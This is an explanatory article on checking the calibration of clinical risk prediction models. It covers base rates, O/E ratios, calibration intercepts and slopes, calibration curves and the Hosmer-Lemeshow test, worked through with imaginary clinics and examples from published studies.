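# Calibration of clinical risk models when disease frequency changes

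## Risk models, base rates and what calibration means

A clinical risk model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's characteristics, such as age, sex, symptoms and test results, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a disease. Doctors use this probability to decide whom to test or treat, and patients use it to judge what to expect. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that there are more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 300 for predicting cardiovascular disease, but that very few reach routine practice.

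A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often patients have the disease. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should turn out to have it. A model can be well calibrated in the hospital where researchers built it but poorly calibrated in another hospital where the disease is more or less common.

### From a patient to a probability

Many risk models are logistic regression models. *A clinical prediction rule for the diagnosis of coronary artery disease* (Genders, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2011) presents one such model for patients with stable chest pain. The model uses only age, sex and the type of pain to estimate the probability that at least one coronary artery has narrowed by half or more. Pain is typical if it sits behind the breastbone, comes on with exertion or emotion, and eases with rest or nitroglycerine. Pain with two of those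 features is atypical, and pain with one or none is non-specific.

Logistic models work in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is ln 0.25 = −1.39. Raising e to the power −1.39 gives the odds of 0.25 again, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds, 0.25/1.25, gives the original 20%. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of +1.39. Models use this scale because log-odds have no limits, so any number of effects can be added together and the result still converts to a probability between 0 and 1.

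Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Establishment and effectiveness evaluation of pre-test probability model of coronary heart disease*, print the chest pain model with rounded coefficients:

log-odds = −4.37 + 0.04 × age + 1.34 if male + 1.91 if the pain is typical, or 0.64 if it is atypical

For a 55-year-old man with atypical pain the sum is −4.37 + 2.20 + 1.34 + 0.64 = −0.19. That means odds of 0.83 and a probability of 45%. For a woman of the same age with the same pain the 1.34 drops out, the log-odds fall to −1.53, and the probability is 18%. (The original table gives 49% and 20%; rounding the coefficients accounts for the gap.)

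Being male multiplies the odds by e^1.34, or about 3.8, for every patient. The change in probability depends on the risk the patient would have if female. For a 55-year-old with atypical pain, the risk rises by 27 percentage points, but for a 35-year-old with non-specific pain it rises only from 5% to 16%.

The −4.37 is the intercept, a constant that isn't tied to any patient characteristic. Changing it shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, which raises or lowers the general level of risk without changing how patients rank. Machine-learning models can seldom be written as a single line like this, but they also use characteristics to calculate a probability, and the same checks apply to them.

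### Present disease, future disease and the base rate

The chest pain model is diagnostic. It estimates the probability that the artery is narrowed today, before anyone has looked. A prognostic model estimates the probability of a future event within a stated time, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, describe diagnosis as a cross-sectional relationship and prognosis as a longitudinal one.

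Each kind of model has its own measure of how common the outcome is, and "base rate" can refer to either. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease now. Incidence is the share who develop it over a stated period. An incidence figure is hard to interpret without that period, because ten-year incidence is higher than one-year incidence.

A disease's base rate is its frequency in a particular setting, and it can differ greatly between settings. Genders and colleagues pooled data from 14 hospitals on 2,260 patients with chest pain who had all been sent for catheter angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. Overall, 58% had coronary artery disease, but the proportion ranged across hospitals from 39% in Charleston, South Carolina, to 76% in Moscow. They found that predictions varied between hospitals with this proportion.

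How common a disease is among patients being tested can depend heavily on how they were referred. In *Prediction model to estimate presence of coronary artery disease*, a 2012 study of 5,677 patients, Genders, Steyerberg and colleagues separated hospital databases of patients referred for catheter angiography from databases of patients referred for a CT scan of the arteries, a less invasive test that doctors order more freely. Some patients in the first group also had CT scans, which showed obstructive disease in 64% of them, compared with 25% of the second group. The researchers thought the difference large enough to give the setting its own term in the model.

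The recorded base rate of a disease also depends on how thoroughly doctors look for it. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk in later groups of patients. One likely reason is that urologists had gone from taking six tissue samples per biopsy to taking twelve, which can raise the recorded base rate even if the disease is no more common.

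### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above patients without it. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also called the c-statistic. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

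Suppose two patients with a disease have predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three without it have 20%, 10% and 5%. Pairing each patient who has the disease with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The 40% patient ranks above all three patients without the disease and the 15% patient ranks above two of them, so the model orders five of the six pairs correctly and the AUC is 0.83.

Dividing every prediction by 20 lowers the two patients with the disease to 2% and 0.75%, and the three without it to 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%. The order is the same, so the model still ranks five of the six pairs correctly and the AUC is still 0.83, but the predictions are now useless as estimates of risk. Swaminathan and colleagues use this twentyfold error to show the danger in a heart attack model. A patient whose real risk is 40% is told it is 2% and goes without preventive treatment that would have helped. The model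 would predict two heart attacks among 100 such patients, when about 40 would occur.

Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination either. If 58% of a hospital's chest pain patients have coronary disease, a model that predicts a 58% risk for every one of them is perfectly calibrated. But its AUC is 0.5, because patients with and without the disease get the same prediction, so it cannot help a doctor decide who needs an angiogram.

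Models that discriminate about equally well can still differ in calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and the NICE version of the Framingham model had 0.776. The difference was too small to matter, but choosing by AUC alone would have favoured the Framingham model, which was the worse calibrated of the two. QRISK2 was well calibrated, while the Framingham model overestimated risk and, at the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, would have selected almost twice as many men for treatment as QRISK2.

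Calibration is hard to check because nobody can observe an individual's risk. As Riley and colleagues point out, we observe only whether the patient had the event. If a model predicts a 10% risk for one patient, neither outcome proves the model right or wrong, so the check needs many patients. The crudest check, called calibration-in-the-large, compares the average predicted risk with the overall observed frequency. A calibration curve makes the comparison at each level of predicted risk.

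A model that is calibrated at every level of predicted risk can still be wrong about particular kinds of patient. The chest pain model gives almost the same risk to a 35-year-old man and a 65-year-old woman with non-specific pain, 18% and 17%. If the true figures were 10% for such men and 25% for such women, and the clinic saw equal numbers of each, the overall rate would still be 17.5% and the model would look calibrated. A stricter standard requires the right risk for every combination of characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call this standard utopian, and the ordinary meaning of calibration does not include it.

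### Development data and new patients

The patients whose records researchers use to build a model are its development data. Testing the model on those same patients makes it look better than it is, because the fitting process picks up accidents of the sample along with real patterns. This is called overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues showed how large the effect can be, using data on 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial. They repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and fitted a model of death within 28 days to each, using four real predictors and ten that were noise. A model built on all the data had an AUC of 0.815. In the small samples, the models' AUCs on their own development data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

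Internal validation corrects for this without new patients. In cross-validation, for instance, researchers divide the development data into groups, build the model on all but one, test it on the group they left out, and repeat until each group has had its turn. In external validation, researchers apply the finished model, unchanged, to different patients, often from another hospital, country or period. Too few studies do this. Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, reviewed 22 studies that predicted mental health problems. Four used external data, and five reported no test on separate patients.

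Internal validation rarely reveals errors in the average prediction, because the patients left out of each round come from the same source as the rest and so have essentially the same base rate. For a logistic model, the average prediction almost always looks right because of how statisticians usually fit the model. They use maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) explains that, at the best-fitting value of the constant, the differences y − π add up to exactly zero over all the patients used to fit the model, where y is 1 for an event and 0 for none, and π is the predicted probability. The predicted probabilities therefore sum to the number of events, and the average predicted risk equals the observed event rate.

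Their example has 105 patients. Five of the 100 patients without a risk factor have the event, as does one of the five with it. The model predicts a risk of 5% for the first group and 20% for the second. Its average prediction across all patients is 5.71%, which matches the observed rate of six events in 105. Not every fitting method preserves this match. Firth's method, which statisticians use to reduce bias in small samples, amounts in this case to adding half a patient to each of the four combinations of risk factor and outcome. Half of the added patients have the event, which raises the average prediction to 6.38%.

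A correct average predicted risk in the development data is mostly a by-product of fitting the model. It is no evidence that the average will be correct in other data, though sometimes it is. Riley and colleagues took a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients from the western United States, and applied it to the other 38,642 patients in the same international trial. The number of deaths was within about 1% of the predicted total. Genders and colleagues found a much larger error when they tested the predecessor of their own model, published by Diamond and Forrester in 1979. It gave women in their fifties with typical chest pain a 79% probability of coronary disease, but only 39% of them had it.

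A changed base rate alone explains little about such failures. Suppose the model that predicts 5% without the risk factor and 20% with it is moved to two imaginary clinics.

| Setting | Share of patients with the risk factor | True risk without it | True risk with it | Base rate | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 5 in 105 | 5% | 20% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Clinic A | 1 in 3 | 5% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
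| Clinic B | 5 in 105 | 8.75% | 35% | 10% | 5.7% |

Both clinics have a base rate of 10%, well above that of the development data. In clinic A, the disease is more common because more patients carry the risk factor, and every prediction is still right. In clinic B, the patients have the same measured characteristics as the original ones, but each has a higher risk than the model predicts. Real settings tend to combine the two. Van Calster and colleagues note that differences in measured characteristics often explain only part of the difference between settings. The question is therefore which predictions stay right when the base rate differs.

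## Comparing the predicted total with the observed total

To check whether a risk model works for its patients, a hospital can start by adding up their predicted risks. The sum is the expected number of cases, which the hospital then compares with the number of patients who turn out to have the disease.

Agreement between the two totals is calibration-in-the-large. Researchers measure it in three ways, each on a different scale.

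### The difference, the ratio and the intercept

Another imaginary clinic, C, has 200 patients. The model gives 100 of them a risk of 10% and the other 100 a risk of 40%, so the predicted total is 10 + 40 = 50 cases. Doctors find 24 cases, 4 in the 10% group and 20 in the 40% group.

The simplest measure is the observed frequency minus the average predicted risk. With y equal to 1 for a patient who has the disease and 0 for one who doesn't, π for the predicted risk and n for the number of patients:

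difference = (sum of y)/n − (sum of π)/n = 24/200 − 50/200 = 12% − 25% = −13 percentage points

The O/E ratio divides the same two totals:

O/E = (sum of y)/(sum of π) = 24/50 = 0.48

Doctors found about half as many cases as the model predicted. Some papers report the inverse ratio, expected over observed cases (E/O), which is above 1 when the model overestimates (here 2.08).

The same error can look very different in size as a difference and as a ratio. If a model expects 25 cases among 1,000 patients and doctors find 12, the O/E ratio is again 0.48, but the average prediction is off by only 1.3 percentage points. The ratio also has an upper limit. A model with an average predicted risk of 50% can't have an O/E ratio above 2, even if every patient has the disease.

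The calibration intercept measures the gap in log-odds. It is the constant that, added to every patient's predicted log-odds, makes the predictions add up to the observed number of cases. Statisticians find it with a logistic regression on the new patients:

log-odds of disease = a + 1 × predicted log-odds

The statistician enters the predicted log-odds as an offset, which fixes their multiplier at 1, whereas an ordinary regression would estimate it. This leaves a as the only unknown. Its maximum likelihood estimate is the value at which the adjusted risks sum to the observed number of cases, just as maximum likelihood makes the average predicted risk equal the observed proportion of cases in the development data.

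For clinic C, trial and error is enough to find the calibration intercept, a. With a = 0, the predicted total is 50 cases. With a = −0.5, the two predicted risks fall to 6.3% and 28.8%, and the total to 35.1. With a = −1, the risks are 3.9% and 19.7%, and the total is 23.6, slightly below the observed 24. With a = −0.98, the risks are 4% and 20%, and the total matches the observed 24. This correction multiplies every patient's odds by e^−0.98, or 0.375.

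Subtracting the log-odds of the average prediction from the log-odds of the observed frequency is not a valid substitute for the regression, because the log-odds of an average differs from the average of the log-odds. Here, the subtraction gives −0.89.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.42 to −0.54, because it is based on only 24 cases. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it for estimating the intercept and slope.

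The calibration intercept can differ from 0 even when the base rate has not changed. Van Calster and colleagues simulated patients with a true event rate of 50%, built a model on 100 of them and tested it on 10,000 more from the same source. The average predicted risk was 55%, the observed rate was 49% and the calibration intercept was −0.28. The development sample was too small to estimate the model's coefficients precisely. When they built the model on 10,000 patients instead, the intercept was −0.04.

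Many prognostic models have no calibration intercept, including the Cox model, the standard regression for the time until an event. According to the guide to the R package CalibrationCurves, a Cox model estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the event rate but leaves the underlying rate unspecified, so any constant would be absorbed into that rate. The package instead reports an O/E ratio at a chosen time.

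### The calibration slope

In clinic D the model makes the same predictions and doctors again find 24 cases, but 8 are in the 10% group and 16 in the 40% group. The difference between the predicted and observed totals, the O/E ratio and the calibration intercept are the same as in clinic C, because each depends only on the predictions and the total number of cases. Adding −0.98 to the log-odds corrects every prediction in clinic C, but in clinic D it produces risks of 4% and 20% where the observed frequencies are 8% and 16%.

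To detect this, the regression has to estimate the multiplier as well:

log-odds of disease = a + b × predicted log-odds

The multiplier b is the calibration slope. When there are only two predicted values, b is the gap between the two observed log-odds divided by the gap between the two predicted log-odds. In clinic D, the observed log-odds are −2.44 and −1.66, a gap of 0.78, and the predicted log-odds are −2.20 and −0.41, a gap of 1.79. The slope is 0.78/1.79 = 0.44. In clinic C, both gaps are 1.79, so the slope is 1.

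A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out. With a slope of 0.5 and a constant of 0, a prediction of 90% corresponds to a real risk of 75%, and a prediction of 10% to a real risk of 25%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together. When the total is also wrong, a model with a low slope need not overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones, although papers often describe it that way. In clinic D, the model overestimates the risk in both groups, more severely in the 40% group.

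Overfitting is the usual cause of a low slope. In simulations by Van Calster and colleagues, a model built on 100 patients had a slope of 0.80, while one built on 10,000 had a slope of 1.00. A small test sample can also give a misleading slope. When the researchers tested the model built on 10,000 patients on just 100 patients, its slope was 0.75, with a standard error of 0.27.

### When the total is right and the risks are wrong

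Suppose that clinic E has 15 cases in the 10% group and 35 in the 40% group. The total of 50 equals the predicted total, so the difference is 0, the O/E ratio is 1 and the calibration intercept is 0. But the model underestimates risk by 5 percentage points in the 10% group and overestimates it by 5 points in the 40% group. These errors cancel in the total but are reflected in the calibration slope, which is 0.62.

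The heart attack model that Riley and colleagues tested behaved similarly. Its O/E ratio was 1.01 and its calibration intercept 0.02, but its slope was 0.72. Predictions up to 15% were about right. Above 20% they were too high, and among patients with predicted risks above 30%, the real risk was roughly 5 to 30 percentage points lower than predicted. Only 7% of patients died, so very small underestimates among the many low-risk patients would have been enough to offset these overestimates in the total.

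A good calibration slope doesn't guarantee an accurate total either. Riley and colleagues also used data from 686 patients to test a model that predicts breast cancer recurrence within five years. Its slope was 1.10, with a confidence interval that included 1, but its O/E ratio was 1.27, so there were 27% more recurrences than the model predicted.

Errors can cancel between hospitals as well as between patients. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The average E/O ratio was 1.02, almost perfect, but the ratio varied so much between studies that a hospital planning to use the model would learn little from the average. The 95% prediction interval for a new population ran from 0.38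 to 2.72, or about 0.4 to 2.6 as an O/E ratio.

### Two numbers called "the calibration intercept"

The regression that estimates the slope also produces a constant, a, which some papers call the calibration intercept. This constant equals the calibration intercept as the term has been used so far only in special cases, such as when the slope is exactly 1. The table shows both values for clinics C, D and E, and for another clinic, F, where the predictions are too close together.

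| Clinic | Cases per 100 at 10% predicted risk | Cases per 100 at 40% predicted risk | O/E ratio | Calibration intercept (slope fixed at 1) | Calibration slope | Constant from the joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 20 | 0.48 | −0.98 | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| D | 8 | 16 | 0.48 | −0.98 | 0.44 | −1.48 |
| E | 15 | 35 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.62 | −0.37 |
| F | 5 | 45 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.53 | +0.42 |

In clinics E and F, the predicted total exactly matches the observed total. Mistaking the last column for the calibration intercept would lead a reader to conclude that the model overestimates risk overall in clinic E and underestimates it in clinic F.

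The joint constant, a, describes only patients with a predicted risk of 50%. That prediction has log-odds of 0, so the slope term drops out and a is the log-odds that the fitted line gives to those patients. In clinic E, a is −0.37, which means that a prediction of 50% would correspond to a real risk of 41%. This figure is an extrapolation because no patient there has a prediction near 50%.

The extrapolation is longer when the disease is rarer. If nearly all predictions are close to 1%, their log-odds are about −4.6. With a slope of 0.8, the joint constant is then about −0.9 even if the predicted total matches the observed total, because −0.9 + 0.8 × (−4.6) is close to −4.6. The confusion is therefore most serious for rare diseases, where a change in base rate is easiest to suspect.

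Readers can check a reported calibration intercept against the O/E ratio. The intercept must be 0 when the ratio is exactly 1, and negative when the ratio is below 1. If a paper reports a ratio close to 1 but an intercept far from 0, it has probably reported the constant estimated jointly with the slope.

Papers can also differ on what the sign of the intercept means. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a 2024 study of a model used across a hospital system, describes the intercept and slope as two results of a single logistic fit. It also interprets an intercept above 0 as overestimation, the reverse of the usual convention.

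### Where the measures came from

David Cox published the regression in 1958 in a four-page *Biometrika* article, "Two further applications of a model for binary regression". He proposed using a logistic model to relate "subjective probabilities" to "objective probabilities". *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) cites Cox for the practical advice that if it rains on only 20% of the days for which a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, people who hear "30%" should assume 20%.

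In *Using Logistic Model Calibration to Assess the Quality of Probability Predictions*, a manuscript from about 1987, Harrell and Lee used Cox's regression to separate errors in the overall level of predictions from errors in their slope. They compared the original predictions with two corrected versions, one with the best constant added and the other with both the best constant and the best slope. For each, they calculated −2 times the log-likelihood, a measure of misfit that is lower when the predictions make the observed outcomes more probable.

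In clinic D the misfit of the original predictions is 171.4. The constant lowers it by 23.4 to 148.0, and adding the slope lowers it by another 4.3 to 143.7. If a correction were unnecessary, chance would produce a drop of more than 3.84 only about one time in 20, so clinic D appears to need both, though most of the improvement comes from correcting the overall level.

Harrell and Lee applied the method to two models that predicted whether patients with lymphoma would respond completely to treatment. Both models were developed on the same 110 patients and tested on another 116. The model whose predictors were selected from 25 candidates needed corrections to both the overall level and the slope. The other model, for which the candidates were condensed before fitting, needed only a moderate correction to the overall level. Because the test patients were the same, the difference in slope must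 have come from how the models were built.

The term calibration-in-the-large comes from psychology. Yates (1982) used it in *External Correspondence*, a study of how well people forecast events, and credited the idea to a paper he had given the year before. He split the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, into parts. One part is the squared difference between the average forecast and the base rate. In clinic C, it contributes 0.13² = 0.017 to a Brier score of 0.121. Yates used calibration-in-the-large to mean the ability to keep this part small, and contrasted it with calibration-in-the-small, the match between forecasts and frequencies at each separate forecast value.

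Yates thought that calibration-in-the-large could reflect a forecaster's general knowledge of how common an event is. A banker, for example, has a fair idea of how many personal loans end in default, while most other people don't. Yates also warned against comparing raw scores between settings with different base rates. In his example, one diagnostician scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have a disease, and another scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. Lower scores are better, but the first diagnostician does worse than if they had forecast the base rate for every patient, which would have scored 0.09. The second does better than the same method would have done in their setting, where it would have scored 0.2475.

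Calibration curves and regression models of those curves had reached medicine by 1988, when Poses, Cebul and Centor discussed them in *Evaluating Physicians' Probabilistic Judgments* as ways to assess the probabilities that doctors themselves estimate.

Researchers now use Yates's term, calibration-in-the-large, for numbers on different scales. For the heart attack model, Riley and colleagues report it as an intercept, in log-odds. *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases* (2022) uses it for the observed risk minus the average predicted risk. For clinic C, the intercept is −0.98 and the difference in risk is −0.13. A reader who mistook −0.13 for an intercept would think that doctors had found about 46 of the 50 expected cases, when they had found 24.

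### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues sorted the meanings of calibration into four levels, each stricter than the last. They call calibration-in-the-large "mean calibration", and clinic E meets this standard.

Weak calibration requires a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, which rules out clinic E. It is weak because two numbers can't describe every pattern of error. Suppose a model predicts risks of 20%, 50% and 80% for three groups of 100 patients each, and the groups have 25, 40 and 85 cases. The observed total is 150, as predicted. The intercept is exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, but the model overestimates the middle group's risk by 10 percentage points.

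Errors like this arise when a model assumes the wrong relationship between a predictor and the outcome. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues generated outcomes that depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, then fitted a model that used the marker's raw value. The calibration intercept and slope were perfect in the development data, as maximum likelihood guarantees for a logistic model, but a smoothed calibration curve showed that the predictions were wrong.

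"Calibration" usually means moderate calibration. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* expresses this as P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r for every r, where S is the predicted risk and Y = 1 means that the patient has the outcome.

Van Calster and colleagues proved that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are, on average, at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one. Suppose treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 20% or more. Patients with any given predicted risk have that risk on average, so it makes sense to treat those with a predicted risk of 20% or more and leave the others untreated. Weak calibration does not guarantee that decisions will be at least as good as treating everyone or no one. Even the guarantee from moderate calibration is modest, because a model that gives every patient the base rate is moderately calibrated, and using it amounts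 to treating everyone or no one.

Strong calibration, the stricter standard, requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of characteristics. In the earlier chest pain example, the errors for 35-year-old men and 65-year-old women cancelled only because the clinic saw equal numbers of each. If three-quarters of these patients were women, 21% would have the disease instead of 17.5%. The model would then be miscalibrated even though no patient's risk had changed, whereas a strongly calibrated model would still be right.

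Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless advise against aiming for it. The model would need exactly the right mathematical form, including every curved effect and every interaction between characteristics. Its coefficients would have to be free of sampling error, which is impossible with a finite data set. Measurement error is another obstacle because it distorts the coefficients and can differ between hospitals. Researchers who aim for a perfect model are likely to build one too complex for their data, and overfitting will make its predictions worse. The model could still leave out a useful predictor, because the standard applies only to the characteristics it includes.

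Nobody could confirm strong calibration in ordinary data. The simulated models had just four predictors with three possible values each, giving 81 combinations. In a test sample of 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so the observed frequency in each of those had to be 0% or 100%. The observed frequencies still did not match the predictions with 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for testing. They matched almost perfectly only when the researchers used 10 million patients for each.

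## Drawing and reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve shows how often patients have the disease at each level of predicted risk. Predicted risk is on the horizontal axis and observed frequency is on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Researchers use the curve to check moderate calibration, because it can reveal errors that the total, the calibration intercept and the slope all miss. The plot's other common name is the reliability diagram (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022, *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*).

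### From groups to a smooth curve

Each patient either has the disease or doesn't, so a plot of the raw outcomes would be two rows of dots, at 0 and 1. To get a frequency, researchers have to combine patients with similar predictions. The simplest way is to sort the patients by predicted risk and divide them into ten equal groups. Each group becomes one point, with its average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of its patients who have the disease on the vertical axis.

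Errors can cancel within a group, just as they can in the total. Suppose a group has 50 patients with a predicted risk of 10% and 50 with a predicted risk of 30%, and 10 patients in each set of 50 have the disease. The average prediction and the observed frequency are both 20%, so the point lies exactly on the diagonal. But the model underestimated the risk of the first 50 patients by half and overestimated that of the others by half.

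Grouping patients can hide miscalibration at high predicted risks, as it does for the heart attack model that Riley and colleagues tested. Most patients had predictions below 20%, so nine of the ten groups fall in that range. The last group combines all the other patients, whose average prediction is about 40%. The grouped plot therefore has no points above about 40%, where the model overestimates risk most. Researchers can also change the number of groups until the plot looks better.

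Smoothing uses every patient and needs no cut-offs. The most common method is loess, a locally weighted regression. To find the height of the curve at a predicted risk of 20%, loess fits a line to the outcomes (0 or 1) of patients with predictions near 20%, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The height of that line at 20% is the height of the curve there. Loess repeats this at all the other predicted risks and joins the results.

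Suppose the window covers predictions within 5 percentage points of 20% and contains only five patients, with predictions of 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24%. The usual weighting formula gives them weights of 0.12, 0.82, 1, 0.82 and 0.12. If only the 22% patient has the disease, the curve's height at 20% is 0.82/2.87, or 29%, while an unweighted average of the five outcomes would be 20%.

The width of the window, or span, should be large enough to smooth out random variation in the sample but small enough to preserve real bends in the curve. Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, found that R's default span of 0.75, which uses three-quarters of the patients in each local fit, worked well. They also compared loess with ten risk groups in 500 simulated data sets per scenario. The two methods agreed on average, but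 the grouped estimates varied more from one data set to the next.

The curve can also be drawn by adding a spline to the logistic regression that estimates the calibration slope. That regression assumes a straight line on the log-odds scale, whereas a spline joins curved pieces at points called knots, so the line can bend. Because this is still a logistic regression, the curve stays between 0% and 100%, which loess does not guarantee.

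Isotonic regression assumes only that the real risk never falls as the predicted risk rises. If four equal groups of patients, in order of predicted risk, have observed frequencies of 5%, 12%, 8% and 20%, the fall from 12% to 8% violates this assumption, so the method merges those two groups and gives both 10%. With individual patients instead of groups, the curve is a series of flat steps. The method doesn't require choosing a smoothing window or knots, but it can't show when a model ranks some patients in the wrong order, and in small samples the end steps are often at 0% or 100%.

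If a prognostic model predicts five-year risk, a patient who leaves the study after three years without the event has no five-year outcome to plot. Researchers often group patients and estimate each group's risk with the Kaplan-Meier method, which allows for incomplete follow-up. Riley and colleagues prefer a smooth curve for these models too, drawn using a flexible survival model or pseudo-values, which are estimated stand-ins for each patient's outcome.

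### The confidence band and the histogram

A calibration curve is an estimate, so it needs a confidence band. The software draws the band 1.96 standard errors above and below the curve at each predicted risk. For the breast cancer model that Riley and colleagues tested, the band at a predicted risk of 80% ran from 78% to 100%, so the actual risk for patients with that prediction might have been close to 80% or much higher.

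The 95% confidence band around a calibration curve is usually pointwise, which means the 95% applies to each predicted risk separately. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the band therefore has more than a 5% chance of missing the diagonal somewhere on the plot. A miss over only a short range of predicted risks is weak evidence of miscalibration.

A histogram of the predicted risks should appear below the curve, preferably with separate bars for patients with and without the outcome. It shows how many patients each part of the curve is based on. When Austin and Steyerberg simulated correctly specified models, the curves nearly coincided in the range of predicted risk that included most patients but scattered in the upper tail. Riley and colleagues also ask for a square plot with undistorted axes, because stretching one axis can make a large error look small.

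### What the shapes mean

The table shows four kinds of miscalibration. In the second and third columns, the real odds are half or double the predicted odds for every patient. In the last two, the calibration slope is 0.5 or 1.5 and predictions of 25% are correct.

| Predicted risk | Real risk if the model overestimates | Real risk if the model underestimates | Real risk if predictions are too extreme | Real risk if predictions are too moderate |
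|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| 25% | 14% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 37% | 63% |
| 75% | 60% | 86% | 50% | 90% |

A model overestimates risk at every level if its curve lies wholly below the diagonal, and underestimates it if the curve lies wholly above. The breast cancer model's curve lay above the diagonal for predictions between 10% and 80%. When the error in log-odds is the same for every patient, the curve bows away from the diagonal and returns to it at both ends, because the same change in odds changes the risk by different amounts. Halving the odds, for example, lowers a prediction of 10% by 5 percentage points and a prediction of 50% by 17.

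If predictions are too extreme, the curve is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it from above. If predictions are too moderate, the curve is steeper and crosses from below.

Real curves often combine these patterns. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of a coronary disease model on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria. The model overestimated risk overall (calibration intercept −1.04), and its predictions were too extreme (slope 0.63).

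A model can lack an important predictor and still have a calibration curve on the diagonal. In one set of simulations, Austin and Steyerberg left out a characteristic that strongly affected risk, along with its interaction with another predictor. The resulting model was moderately but not strongly calibrated. The AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.69 in the most severe case, but on average the calibration curves did not reveal the omission, even with 10,000 patients.

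### Problems with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Many papers report a P value from the Hosmer-Lemeshow test as well as a curve, or in place of one. The test uses the same groups as the grouped plot, usually ten. For each group it calculates

(observed cases − expected cases)² / (n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of patients in the group and p is their average predicted risk. The test adds up the results and compares the sum with the values that chance would produce if the model were calibrated. A small P value suggests miscalibration.

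Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test because its groups are artificial, its P value gives no information about the kind or size of the error, and it has little power to detect miscalibration. Imaginary clinic E, from the previous section, illustrates the last two problems. Grouping its 200 patients by their two predicted risks gives 15 cases in the lower-risk group, where the model predicted 10, and 35 in the higher-risk group, where it predicted 40. The sum is 25/9 + 25/24 = 3.8 and the P value is 0.15, which most readers would take as a pass. If the clinic had 2,000 patients and the same percentages, the model would be no worse, but the sum would be 38 and the P value about 5 in a billion.

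In a small study, the test can easily give a high P value for a badly calibrated model. For this reason, *Risk Prediction Models for New Vertebral Fracture After Vertebral Augmentation*, a systematic review, warns that the test is not sufficient evidence on its own. Researchers still treat it as pass or fail. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and bleeding, accepts a P value above 0.05 as showing good calibration.

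Researchers can also explain away a low P value. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification* reports a P value of 0.002 in the validation group for a model that predicts kidney injury in patients with sepsis. The researchers attributed this partly to the test's sensitivity to sample size, and judged from the curve that the model was adequately calibrated. They may be right, but the test cannot count against a model if researchers treat a high P value as a pass and attribute a low one to sample size.

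### Summarising the curve in one number

Two curves can be hard to compare by eye, especially when they appear in different papers. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the curve and the diagonal:

ICI = (sum of |c − π|)/n

Here π is a patient's predicted risk, c is the height of the curve at that risk, and the sum runs over all n patients. Parts of the curve with many patients therefore count for more. Austin and Steyerberg (2019) introduced the ICI in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, along with E50 and E90, the median and the 90th percentile of the distances between π and c. An older measure, Emax, is the largest such distance anywhere on the curve.

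Suppose the curve is 1 percentage point from the diagonal for 800 patients, 5 points away for 150 and 20 points away for 50. The ICI is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.55 points, or 0.0255. E50 is 1 point, E90 is 5 points and Emax is 20 points. None of these numbers gives the direction of the error, so they can't replace the plot.

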